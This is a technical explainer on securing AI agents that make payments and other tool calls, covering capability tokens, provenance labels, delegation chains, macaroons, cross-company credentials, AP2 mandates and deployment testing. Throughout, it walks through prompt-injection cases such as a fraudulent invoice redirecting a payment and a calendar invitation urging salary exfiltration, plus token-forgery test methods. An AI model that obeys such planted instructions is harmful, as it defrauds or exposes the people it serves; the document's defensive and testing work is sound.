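Even with both arguments protected, the test shows only that a trusted source contains the value. Another supplier's account would also pass, because it is in the register too. The company still needs to limit the call to supplier 2047, as Alice's token does. Qin and colleagues make this distinction in AIRGuard, which checks the agent's authority as well as the trustworthiness of its sources. On a benchmark of attacks through agents' add-ons and helper files, it reduced attack success with Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 36.3% to 5.5%.

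A call with several recipients needs a check on each one. *AGATE* (2026) describes another system based on provenance, in which a call can match even if only one of its recipients is approved. The paper lists this as a limitation.

AgentCap's token also has no field for the recipient or the amount. The policy engine checks these arguments before it issues the token, but the gateway's listed checks compare only the action and the resource. The wrapper must therefore send exactly the arguments the engine approved, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume that attackers cannot tamper with the wrapper. Adding a hash of the arguments to the token would remove this dependence on the wrapper. *PACE* (2026) instead freezes the arguments before checking where they came from, so the approved values cannot change afterwards.

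### What AgentCap achieved in tests

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on all 949 attacks in AgentDojo and on 1,054 in InjecAgent, a benchmark of hidden instructions meant to cause direct harm or steal data. The table compares each model with and without AgentCap. The last column shows how much AgentCap reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, in percentage points.

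| Benchmark | Model | Attack success | User's task completed despite the attack | Loss without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 69.92% | 2.0 points |

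These reductions are large, and the loss in completed tasks is modest. AgentDojo has 97 tasks without attacks, so a 7.2-point loss is seven tasks. The loss on InjecAgent is one or two tasks out of 51. AgentCap refused some legitimate calls because the agent had skipped a prerequisite, held a conflicting permission, or used a value that no trusted source contained.

No attack succeeded with GPT-5.4 in the test, but some succeeded with GPT-4o under the same policies, so AgentCap does not stop every attack. Some of the successful attacks only required the agent to write a certain text, which no check on tool calls can prevent. Others changed an argument that the policy didn't protect, and the rest used a value from a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. The policies had the same gaps when tested with GPT-5.4, and a better attack might have used them.

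Each condition ran only once, so differences of a few tasks could be due to chance. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao did not test attacks adapted to AgentCap, and leave that to future work. They fixed the policies before the tests and included no rules against particular attack texts, but they used the benchmark's task descriptions to write the policies. A company has to write its policy without knowing exactly what employees will ask for, so it will probably see more wrong refusals.

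Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded about as often as with AgentCap, but Progent completed fewer tasks. Without attacks, it completed 68.04%, compared with 78.35% for AgentCap. Under attack, it completed 59.64%, compared with 74.88%. Progent's rules often allowed only the values the model had predicted from the task, so legitimate calls with other values failed. AgentCap accepts any value that a trusted source supports.

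Attacks succeeded against Progent more often in this comparison than in Shi and colleagues' tests, where the success rate was 1.0%. Part of the reason may be that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao restored two attack tasks in the travel section that Shi and colleagues had excluded as unrealistic. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao were also testing a competitor's system, so an independent comparison would be useful.

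### Tracking data from its source

AgentCap compares the values in a call with those it has recorded from each source. Simple matching like this can fail if the agent reformats a value, for example by removing the spaces from an account number. It can also accept a short number that appears in a trusted source for another reason.

The alternative is to label each value when it enters the system and keep the label attached. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) gives a rule for combining values, under which the result keeps all the sources of its parts and gets the lowest of their trust levels. An account number from the invoice therefore stays untrusted even after a reliable program has reformatted it.

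This is hard to apply to a language model, because anything it writes after reading an invoice may depend on the invoice. A cautious system would have to label all its later output as untrusted, including a payment to the correct account. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, avoids this by keeping the invoice away from the model that plans the task. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

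1. A privileged model receives the user's request, but no untrusted content. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs information from an untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and only returns a value, such as a name or an amount.
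4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

The false note can never reach the privileged model, so it cannot add a step to the plan. But if the plan takes the account number from the invoice, the quarantined model may return the fraudster's number, and the plan will pay the wrong account even though its steps haven't changed. Separating the two models is therefore not enough to protect Alice's payment, and the policy must also reject any account number that comes from the invoice. The policy would allow a plan that looks up the account in the supplier register.

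CaMeL applies its policy only when the agent is about to make a call. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before the agent calls any tool. One of its rules rejects any plan that sends money if the recipient or the amount depends on an untrusted source. A plan that copied the account from the invoice would fail before the agent opened the invoice. The privileged model would get an explanation and could write a new plan that used the register. Another extension, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), applies CaMeL to systems with several agents.

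Such systems can offer stronger guarantees than a benchmark test. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves that, in a formal model of agents, changes to untrusted data cannot influence any value labelled as trusted. The proof assumes the labels are correct, so it doesn't help if a fraudster has already got into the supplier register.

The main drawback is that the agent can no longer do some tasks. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe Fides, a similar system from Microsoft, in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. They report that Fides with its policies stopped every AgentDojo attack they tried. But with GPT-4o and no attack, it completed only 52.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for an ordinary agent without these checks. Some failures came from the model's trouble with the unfamiliar method, and a stronger model, o1, did better overall.

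Other failures were by design. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of calls would work whatever the data contains, as is the case for 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks. In many banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what the system is meant to prevent.

Payments need a policy that requires a call's arguments to be trusted, as well as the decision to make the call. Under a simpler rule that Costa and colleagues discuss, a call is safe if the decision to make it came from trusted text, even if its arguments did not. That rule suits a message that summarises some emails, because the summary has to come from the emails. For Alice's invoice, it would let the plan pay whatever account the quarantined model returned.

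### "Pay whatever the invoice says"

Suppose Alice types only "pay whatever the invoice says". She is allowed to pay invoices, the instruction is genuine, and it tells the agent to take the details, including the account number, from the document. *AGATE* notes more generally that legitimate work with files can produce the same path from source to destination as an attack.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) includes a worked example of this kind. A user asks an agent to read a file and pay the electricity bill in it, and the agent takes the account number and the amount of €156.90 from the file. The paper concludes that the system should allow the payment because the file contains an ordinary bill with no instructions to the agent, the arguments match the bill, and the user asked for a payment based on the file.

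This reasoning is sensible for an honest bill, but a fraudulent invoice can meet the same conditions. The fraudster only has to leave out instructions and print their own account number in the usual place.

The table applies the other systems' rules to Alice's short request. It assumes that the company has made the registered accounts ScopeGate's permitted list and has marked the register as trusted in the systems that use provenance.

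| System | Fraudulent invoice with a new account | Honest invoice with the registered account |
|---|---|---|
| ScopeGate | Refuses | Pays any amount up to the ceiling |
| Intent certificate | Refuses or asks Alice for details | Refuses or asks Alice for details |
| Progent, if its first rules allow only reading the invoice | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| AgentCap with its sample policy | Refuses | Pays if the agent has looked up the account |
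| CaMeL with CaMeLoT's payment rule | Refuses | Refuses, because the amount comes from the invoice |

Alice can delegate only the decisions she is entitled to make. She may decide how much to pay within her limit, so she may also let the agent take the amount from the invoice, even if that is careless. But she may not let it take the bank account from the invoice, because only the finance director may approve a new account. The policy should therefore accept the invoice amount up to Alice's limit, preferably after comparing it with a purchase order, but take the account from the register.

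If there is no purchase order, the system can ask Alice to confirm the amount. The confirmation must show what the call will really do. In *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a web page disguises a transfer of 5,000 as a button labelled "Save draft". The system's record of the action shows the transfer, the real recipient and the amount, and marks the information as coming from the page.

Someone who asks a personal agent to pay a new plumber has no supplier register and no finance director. The account number may appear only on the bill, so tracing it to the bill doesn't show whose account it is. The payer has to check it against an account number obtained another way, for instance by calling the plumber on the phone number used to book the job.

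## Passing permission to other agents and organisations

A larger company might split Alice's task among three agents. The invoice agent receives her request, a checking agent compares the invoice with the purchase order, and a payment agent sends the money. Suppose the checking agent reads the false note and tells the payment agent that the finance director has approved the new account. The payment agent has no better reason to believe this message than the checking agent had to believe the invoice. If the checking agent signed the message, the signature would prove who sent it, but the checking agent has no authority to approve accounts.

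Surapani and colleagues describe a similar failure. A user lets an agent summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains a payment request. The agent forwards the request to a finance agent but doesn't tell it that the user gave permission only to read. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through.

In AgentCap, agents can exchange messages, but each agent can act only with its own tokens. To let another agent act on its behalf, an agent has to sign a new token derived from one it already holds. This produces a chain of signed tokens leading back to the policy engine.

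### The attenuation rule

Every new token in the chain must be no broader than the one before it. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao write τ for the parent token and τ′ for the child, and allow the child only if all of these hold:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

When one agent passes a permission to another, the action a and the resource r stay the same. The call budget b cannot increase, and the expiry time e cannot move later. The depth d, which is the number of times agents can still pass the permission on, must fall at every step, so no chain can go on forever. The policy must also allow the first agent's type to delegate to the second agent's type.

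With invented numbers, the tokens for Alice's invoice could look like this:

| Token | Holder | Action | Resource | Calls | Expires | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice agent | Read | Purchase orders | 10 | 10:05 | 2 |
| 2, from token 1 | Checking agent | Read | Purchase orders | 4 | 10:03 | 1 |
| 3 | Invoice agent | Pay | Supplier 2047 | 1 | 10:05 | 1 |
| 4, from token 3 | Payment agent | Pay | Supplier 2047 | 1 | 10:04 | 0 |

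Suppose the misled checking agent tries to derive a token from token 2 that lets the payment agent make two payments to any account until 10:10. AgentCap rejects the request because the new token would allow paying instead of reading, apply to a different resource, and expire after token 2 does at 10:03. Any one of these is enough for rejection, even though the two calls are within token 2's budget of four and the new token's depth of 0 is below token 2's depth of 1. The payment agent cannot pass on token 4, because that token's depth is 0.

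The rule requires the resource to stay the same, so an agent with a token for all suppliers cannot pass on a token for supplier 2047 alone. The company therefore has to choose the resource carefully when it issues the first token. The budget also doesn't limit spending. To do that, the company would need another condition, m′ ≤ m, where m is the maximum amount of money. Subramanian and Sengupta use money limits in their holiday example, in which the user gives a coordinating agent a limit of $5,000 and the coordinator gives a flight agent a limit of $1,500.

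The formula also compares each child token only with its parent. If the coordinator gave four agents $1,500 each, every token would pass, but the agents could spend $6,000 in total. To prevent this, the broker can count each payment against every token further up the chain. All the services that accept these tokens must then share one running total.

### Checking the whole chain

When the payment agent presents token 4, the gateway first verifies the invoice agent's signature on it. It then compares token 4's limits with the limits recorded for token 3 when the invoice agent delegated. It checks that nobody has revoked either token, and finally verifies the policy engine's signature on token 3. It repeats these checks for each call, even if the same chain was valid a moment ago.

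Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that this took a median of 0.15 milliseconds for a three-level chain. In two of their test scenarios, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

A list of the agents involved is weaker evidence than such a chain. OAuth token exchange can record earlier actors by nesting one `act` claim inside another, but the standard treats these entries as information only. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) describes a flaw reported to the OAuth working group in February. A compromised intermediary can submit a subject token from one task and an actor token from another. The server may then sign a new token recording a delegation that never happened, such as one from Alice to an agent that was working for somebody else.

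Sweeney's Internet-Draft, an individual proposal, prevents this with a signed receipt for every step. Each receipt contains the IDs of the parent and child tokens and of both agents, along with the permissions passed on. Two tokens from different tasks have no receipt connecting them.

### Macaroons

In these designs, somebody has to compare the new limits with the old ones. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents a credential, the macaroon, that avoids this comparison. Any holder can add restrictions, called caveats, to a macaroon without asking the issuer.

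It relies on HMAC, a function that computes a code from a secret key and a message. Suppose the broker issues a macaroon with the identifier `id`, using a secret key K that only the broker knows. It adds a first caveat, and the invoice agent adds a second before handing the macaroon to the payment agent:

- s₀ = HMAC(K, `id`)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "supplier = 2047 and amount ≤ 4200")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "time < 10:04")

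Each code is the key for the next one. The macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats and only the latest code, so the invoice agent receives s₁ and the payment agent receives s₂. The payment agent can add a third caveat by using s₂ as the key. It cannot remove the time limit, because it would need s₁, which it cannot work out from s₂.

To verify the macaroon, the broker finds K from the identifier, recomputes the codes in order and compares the last one with the code it received. It then checks every caveat against the actual request. All of them must be true, so if a payment agent added "amount ≤ 10000", the limit of 4,200 would still apply.

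A caveat can also require confirmation from another service. The invoice agent could add one saying that the purchasing system must confirm the delivery of the goods:

1. The invoice agent picks a new key and encrypts it twice, once for the purchasing system together with the condition, and once with the macaroon's current code.
2. The payment agent sends the first encrypted copy to the purchasing system.
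3. If the goods have arrived, the purchasing system uses the key to create a second macaroon, which may expire within seconds.
4. The payment agent ties the second macaroon to the first, so that nobody can reuse the confirmation with a different macaroon, and sends both to the broker.
5. The broker recomputes the code from step 1, decrypts its copy of the key and verifies the confirmation.

The broker doesn't need any relationship with the purchasing system for this, but whoever adds the caveat has to choose a trustworthy service.

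Macaroons have two drawbacks here. They are bearer credentials unless a caveat ties them to a particular client, and only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it. Verification requires K, which the service can't safely share because anyone with K could rewrite the caveats. This works inside Alice's company, but another company would need a public-key version, which Birgisson and colleagues also outline.

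### Crossing into another company

Suppose the invoice agent tries to fetch the original invoice from the supplier's billing system, where it would find the supplier's real bank account. The supplier runs its own authorisation server, which has no record of the agent.

If Alice can already log in to the supplier's system with her company account, the two companies can build on that. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, describe how:

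1. The agent's application sends Alice's login statement to her company's identity provider and asks for access to the billing system.
2. The identity provider returns a signed grant addressed to the supplier's authorisation server.
3. That server already trusts the identity provider for logins, so it verifies the grant and issues its own access token for the billing system.

Alice's company can refuse at step 2 and the supplier at step 3. The proposal is an IETF working-group document, which gives it more standing than an individual draft, though it is not yet a standard. It applies a more general method for carrying identity and authorisation information between organisations. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster and colleagues, 2026) describes that method. Sweeney points out that the general method does not limit what each party in a chain may do.

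Many companies have no shared login system. In *Cross-Domain AuthZ Information sharing for Agents*, Diaconu, Yannuzzi and colleagues (2026) propose identifying an agent by a web address. A supplier's server downloads a document from that address containing a signed credential with the agent's permissions and a link to its public keys. The document is public, so confidential information must be left out or hidden behind hashes, as in SD-JWT.

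Anyone who took over the web address could replace the keys and pose as the agent. Diaconu and colleagues therefore recommend that servers raise an alert when the key address or the credential changes unexpectedly.

**Which issuers to trust.** Like the broker, the supplier's server must have an explicit list of issuers whose credentials it accepts. Diaconu and colleagues recommend that each entry also state which types of credential the company may issue, which resources those credentials can open and when the supplier will review the arrangement. This limits the damage if a company issues false credentials or someone steals its signing key.

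The claim "read invoices" may cover one customer's invoices at Alice's company and every customer's at the supplier. The draft forbids servers to assume that a claim from another organisation means the same as their own, so the supplier would have to translate Alice's claim into something like "read the invoices of customer 881".

Only after this translation can the server calculate what an agent may do. Suppose the invoice agent asks the supplier's billing agent to fetch the invoice. Diaconu and colleagues give the billing agent only the permissions that appear in all four of these sets:

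| Set | Permissions for customer 881 |
|---|---|
| What the invoice agent may pass on | Read invoices, read delivery notes |
| What the billing agent holds itself | Read invoices, read delivery notes, issue credit notes |
| What the invoice agent passed on for this task | Read invoices |
| What the supplier allows for outside requests | Read invoices, read payment status |

The result is permission to read invoices. The billing agent cannot issue a credit note for this task, although it holds that permission itself.

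The supplier needs to know which company the agent works for, what it may do and until when. It probably doesn't need Alice's home department or payment limit. Even with a short credential, if the agent's ID never changes, two suppliers could compare their logs and find out that the company is asking both for prices. Changing the ID for each session makes this harder, but investigators still need to know which agent made a request, so Alice's company can keep a private record that links each temporary ID to the agent.

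### Cancelling a chain

If Alice cancels her request, every token derived from it should stop working. In Sweeney's design, a central server issues all the tokens and makes the calls for the agents. It must invalidate the cancelled token within one second and all its descendants within five. If Alice cancels at 10:01:00, a payment agent further down the chain might still get a payment through at 10:01:04, and no token system can recall a bank transfer that has already gone out.

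These limits are requirements in a draft, and Sweeney reports no measurements. They also require a request to the central server at every step, whereas the holder of a macaroon can pass it on without contacting anyone. Sweeney accepts the extra requests because they make fast cancellation possible.

Another company may learn of the cancellation much later. Diaconu and colleagues require the receiving server to verify the whole chain, but only recommend that it consider whether somebody has revoked part of it, where that information is available. If the supplier checks at 10:00:30 and stores the result for ten minutes, it could keep accepting the cancelled token until 10:10:30, unless the token expires first. If the token expired at 10:04, the delay would be three minutes at most. Because no child token can outlast its parent, a short lifetime on the first token limits this delay for the entire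 chain.

The sample credential in Diaconu and colleagues' draft is valid for a year. It contains an address where servers can look up its status, and they would have to do so because the credential lasts so long. The companies also need a way to notify each other immediately if a signing key is stolen, since the theft affects every credential from that issuer.

### Signed mandates for purchases

Online shopping already has a detailed protocol for this kind of delegation, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses signed permissions called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay.

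Suppose Alice asks a shopping agent to buy a scanner for at most €300 from either of two shops while she is in a meeting.

1. The agent drafts two open mandates, which contain conditions rather than a finished purchase. They list the acceptable scanners and shops, the price limit and the agent's public key.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary software without a language model, shows the conditions to Alice. She confirms her identity, for instance with a fingerprint, and the surface signs the mandates.
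3. The agent finds a scanner for €280. The shop signs a description of the order.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for this order and ties them to it with a hash.
5. The service that holds Alice's card details checks the open and closed payment mandates and releases a payment credential for this purchase.
6. The shop compares the checkout mandates with the order. Its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to the order and takes the money.

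If Alice is present at the end, she can approve the finished order herself, and the open mandates are unnecessary.

The agent cannot spend €2,800 or use a third shop, because ordinary software checks the conditions in steps 5 and 6. Preventing a second purchase is harder. AP2 forbids the agent to reuse an open mandate unless it has received a signed rejection of the first attempt. But the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the service with the card details should also record which mandates it has accepted. For repeated purchases, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines an overall budget, which somebody has to enforce by adding up the earlier payments. The current version of AP2 does not cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another.

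In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) attacked an earlier version of AP2. They built a shopping system with four agents, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In the first attack, a merchant hid an instruction to rank a product first in that product's description. The system did so in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted what the user had asked for. Without the attack, the system showed no such bias in ten trials.

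The signatures remained valid throughout because they prove what the user approved, not how the agent chose it. However, the study measured rankings rather than completed purchases. In the version the study tested, the user still had to approve the order, and an attentive user might have noticed the wrong shoes. A user would be less likely to notice that a better pair was missing from the list.

In the second attack, a user claimed a different identity to get other customers' data, and succeeded in two of ten trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could be from about 3% to 56%. The agent accepted the claimed identity without checking it again, as Ash did with the copied display name. An ordinary access check on the customer database would have stopped the attack.

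AP2's current version, released after this study, deals with part of the problem by requiring ordinary code for every validation step, even where a role uses a language model to communicate. It doesn't specify how the shopping agent works out what the user wants and drafts the mandates, so a shop could still mislead the agent into listing only that shop's overpriced scanner in step 1. If Alice signed that list without noticing, the purchase would pass every later check.

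### When narrow permissions add up

Even if every chain follows the attenuation rule, several permissions together can allow something that none allows alone. Suppose one agent at Alice's company may add suppliers to the register, and the payment agent may pay any registered supplier up to €5,000. Neither agent alone can pay an unregistered fraudster, but if the first registers the fraudster, the second can make the payment. Companies have long prevented this among employees by not letting the same person add suppliers and pay them. Separating the permissions helps less with agents, because one fraudulent document might mislead both.

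An assistant with access to a calendar, emails, contacts and location data might also combine them to infer a relationship that no source reveals on its own. Surapani and colleagues compare this to an old attack on statistical databases, in which someone combines harmless answers to work out a protected fact.

AgentCap bans certain combinations of permissions and includes a program that checks a policy for dangerous pairs before anyone uses the policy. For a customer-service policy with eight permissions, the program checked all 28 pairs and found six that the policy prohibited. It also found that no agent could ever get permission to delete a customer, because two rules contradicted each other.

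If a company forbids a group of three permissions, AgentCap bans every pair within it, including harmless pairs. Checking larger groups quickly becomes impractical for people, since 100 permissions form 4,950 pairs but 161,700 groups of three. AgentCap also checks only permissions held in the same session, so it would not stop an agent from registering a supplier on Monday and paying it in a separate session on Friday.

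Separate agents can get round such a ban by exchanging messages. If one agent may read salaries and another may send emails, the first can put the salaries in an ordinary message to the second. The first agent passes no token, so the attenuation rule doesn't apply. The labels that CaMeL and Fides attach to data could stop the email, but only if they travel with the message and the second agent's system enforces them.

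A company can still block combinations it knows to be dangerous. For example, it can total the payments to each supplier across all agents and sessions, and require a person's approval before a newly registered supplier gets its first payment. Even keeping a total is difficult across companies, because each company sees only the requests that reach its own systems. A supplier that knew about all the other requests could more easily spot a harmful combination, but it would also learn a lot about Alice's company that it shouldn't know.

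## Testing a deployment

Before the invoice agent handles real money, someone at Alice's company has to accept or reject the whole arrangement. That person needs a test copy of the system with a simulated bank, and should test in this order:

1. credentials that the broker must refuse
2. calls outside the scope of a valid credential
3. calls that go round the broker
4. calls within the scope that untrusted content has prompted
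5. legitimate calls that must succeed

If a forged credential, an out-of-scope call or a bypass gets through even once, the company should reject the deployment until the fault is fixed, because ordinary software makes these decisions and would repeat the mistake. The results for prompted calls and legitimate calls also depend on the model, so the company has to decide beforehand what rates it will accept.

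The test copy needs the same policy and settings as the real system, because a single setting can change the results. Ding and colleagues tested attacks that exploit the delay between checking a server and using it. Their system stopped all of the attacks when it accepted checks up to 50 milliseconds old, but none when it accepted checks up to five seconds old.

### Credentials the broker must refuse

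The tester first sends Alice's genuine request and confirms that it succeeds. Each test then changes one thing:

| Credential | How to produce it |
|---|---|
| Unsigned | Remove the signature and set the algorithm to `none` |
| Altered | Change €4,200 to €42,000 after the issuer has signed |
| Forged | Sign the same claims with the tester's own key |
| Expired | Use a genuine token ten minutes after its issue |
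| Dated in the future | Have the test issuer sign a token dated ten minutes ahead |
| For another service | Use a genuine token with a different audience |
| Stolen | Send a genuine token with a proof made with another key |
| Revoked | Cancel the token, then use it |
| Replayed | Send a successful request again |

In every case, the broker should refuse, the log should show the right reason, and the simulated bank should show no new payment. *Agent Transfer Protocol* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to exchange messages, describes tests of this kind. Each test broke a single rule, and the researchers checked the error code and whether a message had arrived. Testing one rule at a time matters because if a token is both expired and meant for another service, a refusal doesn't show that the broker checks expiry times.

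The table includes a future date because of a flaw Leong found in a test system for agent memory. A record dated 600 seconds ahead had a negative age, so it passed a check that only rejected old records. An attacker would have needed a valid signing key to exploit this. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) describes simpler mistakes found in practice, where servers forwarded tokens without verifying them properly or ran tools without checking the client's permissions.

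Replay needs a second test, because an agent that gets no reply may request a new token for the same payment. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026), agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs, and in 58.0% of the runs where the confirmation was lost. A system that only tracked token IDs refused every used token but issued a new one each time an agent repeated its proposal. The tester should therefore let a payment go through, discard the reply and let the agent continue. The test passes if the simulated bank shows only one payment.

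A tester can switch off one check at a time in the test copy to see whether the tests detect its absence. When Ding and colleagues did this, 20 of 190 attacks succeeded without the freshness checks, and 30 succeeded without the limits on which other services a tool could contact. Legitimate requests still worked in both cases.

### Calls outside the scope

The tester uses a valid token for supplier 2047 to request a payment of €4,200.01, a payment to another supplier, a payment to the fraudster's account and a change to the supplier register. The broker should refuse all four.

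Some requests appear to be within the scope but are not. In Leong's test, a token allowed deletions in one folder, which contained a symbolic link (an entry that leads to a different place on the disk). Checking only the text of the path would have allowed all 34 attempts to delete files through the link, but a check that followed the link before deciding refused them all. The company should look for similar cases in its own systems, such as a supplier number that the register redirects to another company after a merger.

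Surapani and colleagues trace a refusal from the user's request to the log. In their example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary information to an outside address.

1. The system gives the assistant permission to read that week's calendar, but not to send or change anything.
2. The assistant reads the calendar, and the system labels the invitations as untrusted.
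3. The assistant proposes looking up the salary. The system refuses because this is outside the permission and the request came from untrusted text.
4. The assistant proposes emailing the outside address, and the system refuses again.
5. The system logs the decision, the rule behind it and the sources involved, and links the entry to the user's session.
6. The user can confirm the refusal, approve the action once or narrow the permission.

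Neither refusal requires the system to recognise the invitation as malicious. A check at the email service receives a valid token and an outside address, so it must either block all such emails or allow this one. A check in the agent's own software can trace where the request came from, but it misses calls that bypass that software. The tester should therefore try the same forbidden call at both places.

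### Calls that go round the broker

The tester tries to reach the payment service directly from the agent's machine, first without a credential and then with an old key. Both attempts should fail. The tester also looks for tools that the broker doesn't cover. In Leong's test, three calls named a code-execution tool that was not on the list of tools to check. The sandbox returned a dummy result, so the calls had no effect, but the test didn't show that the check would have stopped a real tool.

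Tests sent through the broker cannot reveal a path around it. The company should therefore ask the payment service for a list of every credential it accepts and account for each one.

### Permitted calls that nobody wanted

The October 2026 version of Leong's sandbox test covers most of these groups. It used GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 1,350 trials. An admission check verified each record's HMAC before the model could read the record, and a second check compared every deletion with a token held outside the model.

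| What the trial contained | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A forged, altered, replayed, outdated or unsigned record | 750 | The admission check rejected every record |
| A validly signed malicious record, but no token | 150 | 123 deletion attempts, all refused |
| A signed malicious record aimed outside the token's scope | 108 | No deletions |
| A signed malicious record aimed inside the token's scope | 42 | Deletions in 31 trials |
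| A legitimate request to delete files | 150 | Deletions in 120 trials |
| A legitimate request to list or archive files | 150 | A tool call in 146 trials |

The 750 rejections show that the software handles these kinds of bad record correctly, but they don't measure resistance to an attacker who studies each refusal and tries something else. The check is a fixed calculation, so a record with the wrong code fails every time. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point about its own tests, which repeated each of five attacks 100 times. Leong did not test an adaptive attacker who steals the signing key, sends two requests at the same moment, or finds a message that two programs read differently.

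The system deleted no file outside a token's scope in any of the 1,350 trials. This is weaker evidence than 1,350 tests would be, because 750 trials ended before the model received anything, and the models tried only 83 times to delete something outside the scope. Those attempts came from 16 attack texts and three models, so they were not 83 independent tests.

In each of the 31 harmful deletions, a trusted program had signed text that an attacker controlled, and the agent already held a token for the folder named in that text. Every check worked as designed. The token limited the damage to one folder, but it could not show whether the user wanted the files deleted.

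Alice's company can test this by having her ask the agent to pay invoice 318 only if the goods have arrived, and using a test invoice that falsely says they have. The supplier, account and amount are correct, so a broker that checks only those will allow the payment. The tester should expect this result unless the policy also requires a delivery record from the warehouse. Without that rule, the company has to require a person's approval or accept that it may pay €4,200 too early.

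### Attackers who adapt

Fixed attack texts are a poor test of any defence that relies on a model recognising an attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested PIGuard, a filter for injected instructions, with GPT-4o-mini. None of the fixed attacks succeeded, but 28.0% of attacks adapted to the filter did. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that defences with almost no reported successful attacks on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. The tester should therefore know how the defence works and be free to change the attack after each failure.

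An attack can also fail because the attacking program is weak. *RAISED* tried to optimise attacks against its defence, but for most combinations of model and defence the optimiser never had a successful attack to learn from. The paper rightly doesn't count these failures as evidence of robustness. The tester should run the same attack on a copy without the defence, where it ought to succeed.

It is worth asking how many attack cases in a test actually reached the checks. In Leong's larger set of 473, only 33 did. The results still recorded the other 440 as not having bypassed the checks.

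### How many trials a zero needs

With the forged labels, 15 runs without a success still left room for a true rate of about 18%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same calculation to work out how many trials a test needs. To have less than a 5% chance of missing an attack that works with probability p, the tester needs n independent trials, where

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

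For p = 1%, this gives 298.1, which rounds up to 299 trials. For p = 0.1%, it takes 2,995. As a quick approximation, zero successes in n trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n.

Suppose fraudsters send the company 100 invoices a year, each for €4,200. The table shows the highest success rate consistent with an observed rate of zero, at 95% confidence, and the yearly loss at that rate.

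| Trials without a successful attack | True rate could be up to | Yearly loss at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | €39,900 |
| 299 | 1% | €4,200 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | €420 |

Thirty trials would be too few here, but 299 may be enough if the company can bear one loss a year. The calculation assumes that real attacks resemble the test attacks, which no number of trials can guarantee.

Trials with similar attack texts also provide less evidence than independent trials. Suppose the tester writes 12 invoices and makes 25 versions of each, for 300 trials. If results for versions of the same invoice have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4. The 300 trials then provide about as much evidence as 88 independent ones, and the true rate could be over 3%. If an expert tries 100 wordings, each based on the response to the last, the whole sequence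 counts as one independent trial.

For fixed checks, one well-chosen test of each rule, repeated after every change to the software, is more useful than sending the same forged token 299 times. The company should save large samples for tests in which the model's behaviour affects the result.

### Legitimate calls and false refusals

A broker can stop every attack by refusing every request, so a test should also measure the false denial rate, the share of legitimate requests that the system refuses. Surapani and colleagues complain that studies almost always leave this rate out. *CoSec* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several communities, combines both concerns by measuring the share of trials in which the agent completed the user's task and caused no security failure.

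Suppose Alice requests a genuine payment in 100 test runs, and each time the mailbox also contains a fraudulent invoice. The numbers are invented.

| Set-up | Fraudster got paid | Genuine payment made | Genuine payment made and fraudster not paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No broker | 30 | 96 | 67 |
| A broker that refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A broker with the company's policy | 1 | 90 | 89 |

The company should report all three numbers, because the last column alone doesn't distinguish a fraud from a delay. It should also find out why ten genuine payments failed in the bottom row. If the broker refused them, the policy may be too strict. If the agent never requested them, loosening the policy would make fraud easier without fixing the failures.

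A total can be misleading. In Leong's test, 120 of 150 deletions succeeded, but Claude Sonnet 5 managed only 25 of its 50. The checks didn't cause this low score, which was mostly due to the test software cutting off the model's output after 500 tokens. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it managed 49, and the total rose to 144.

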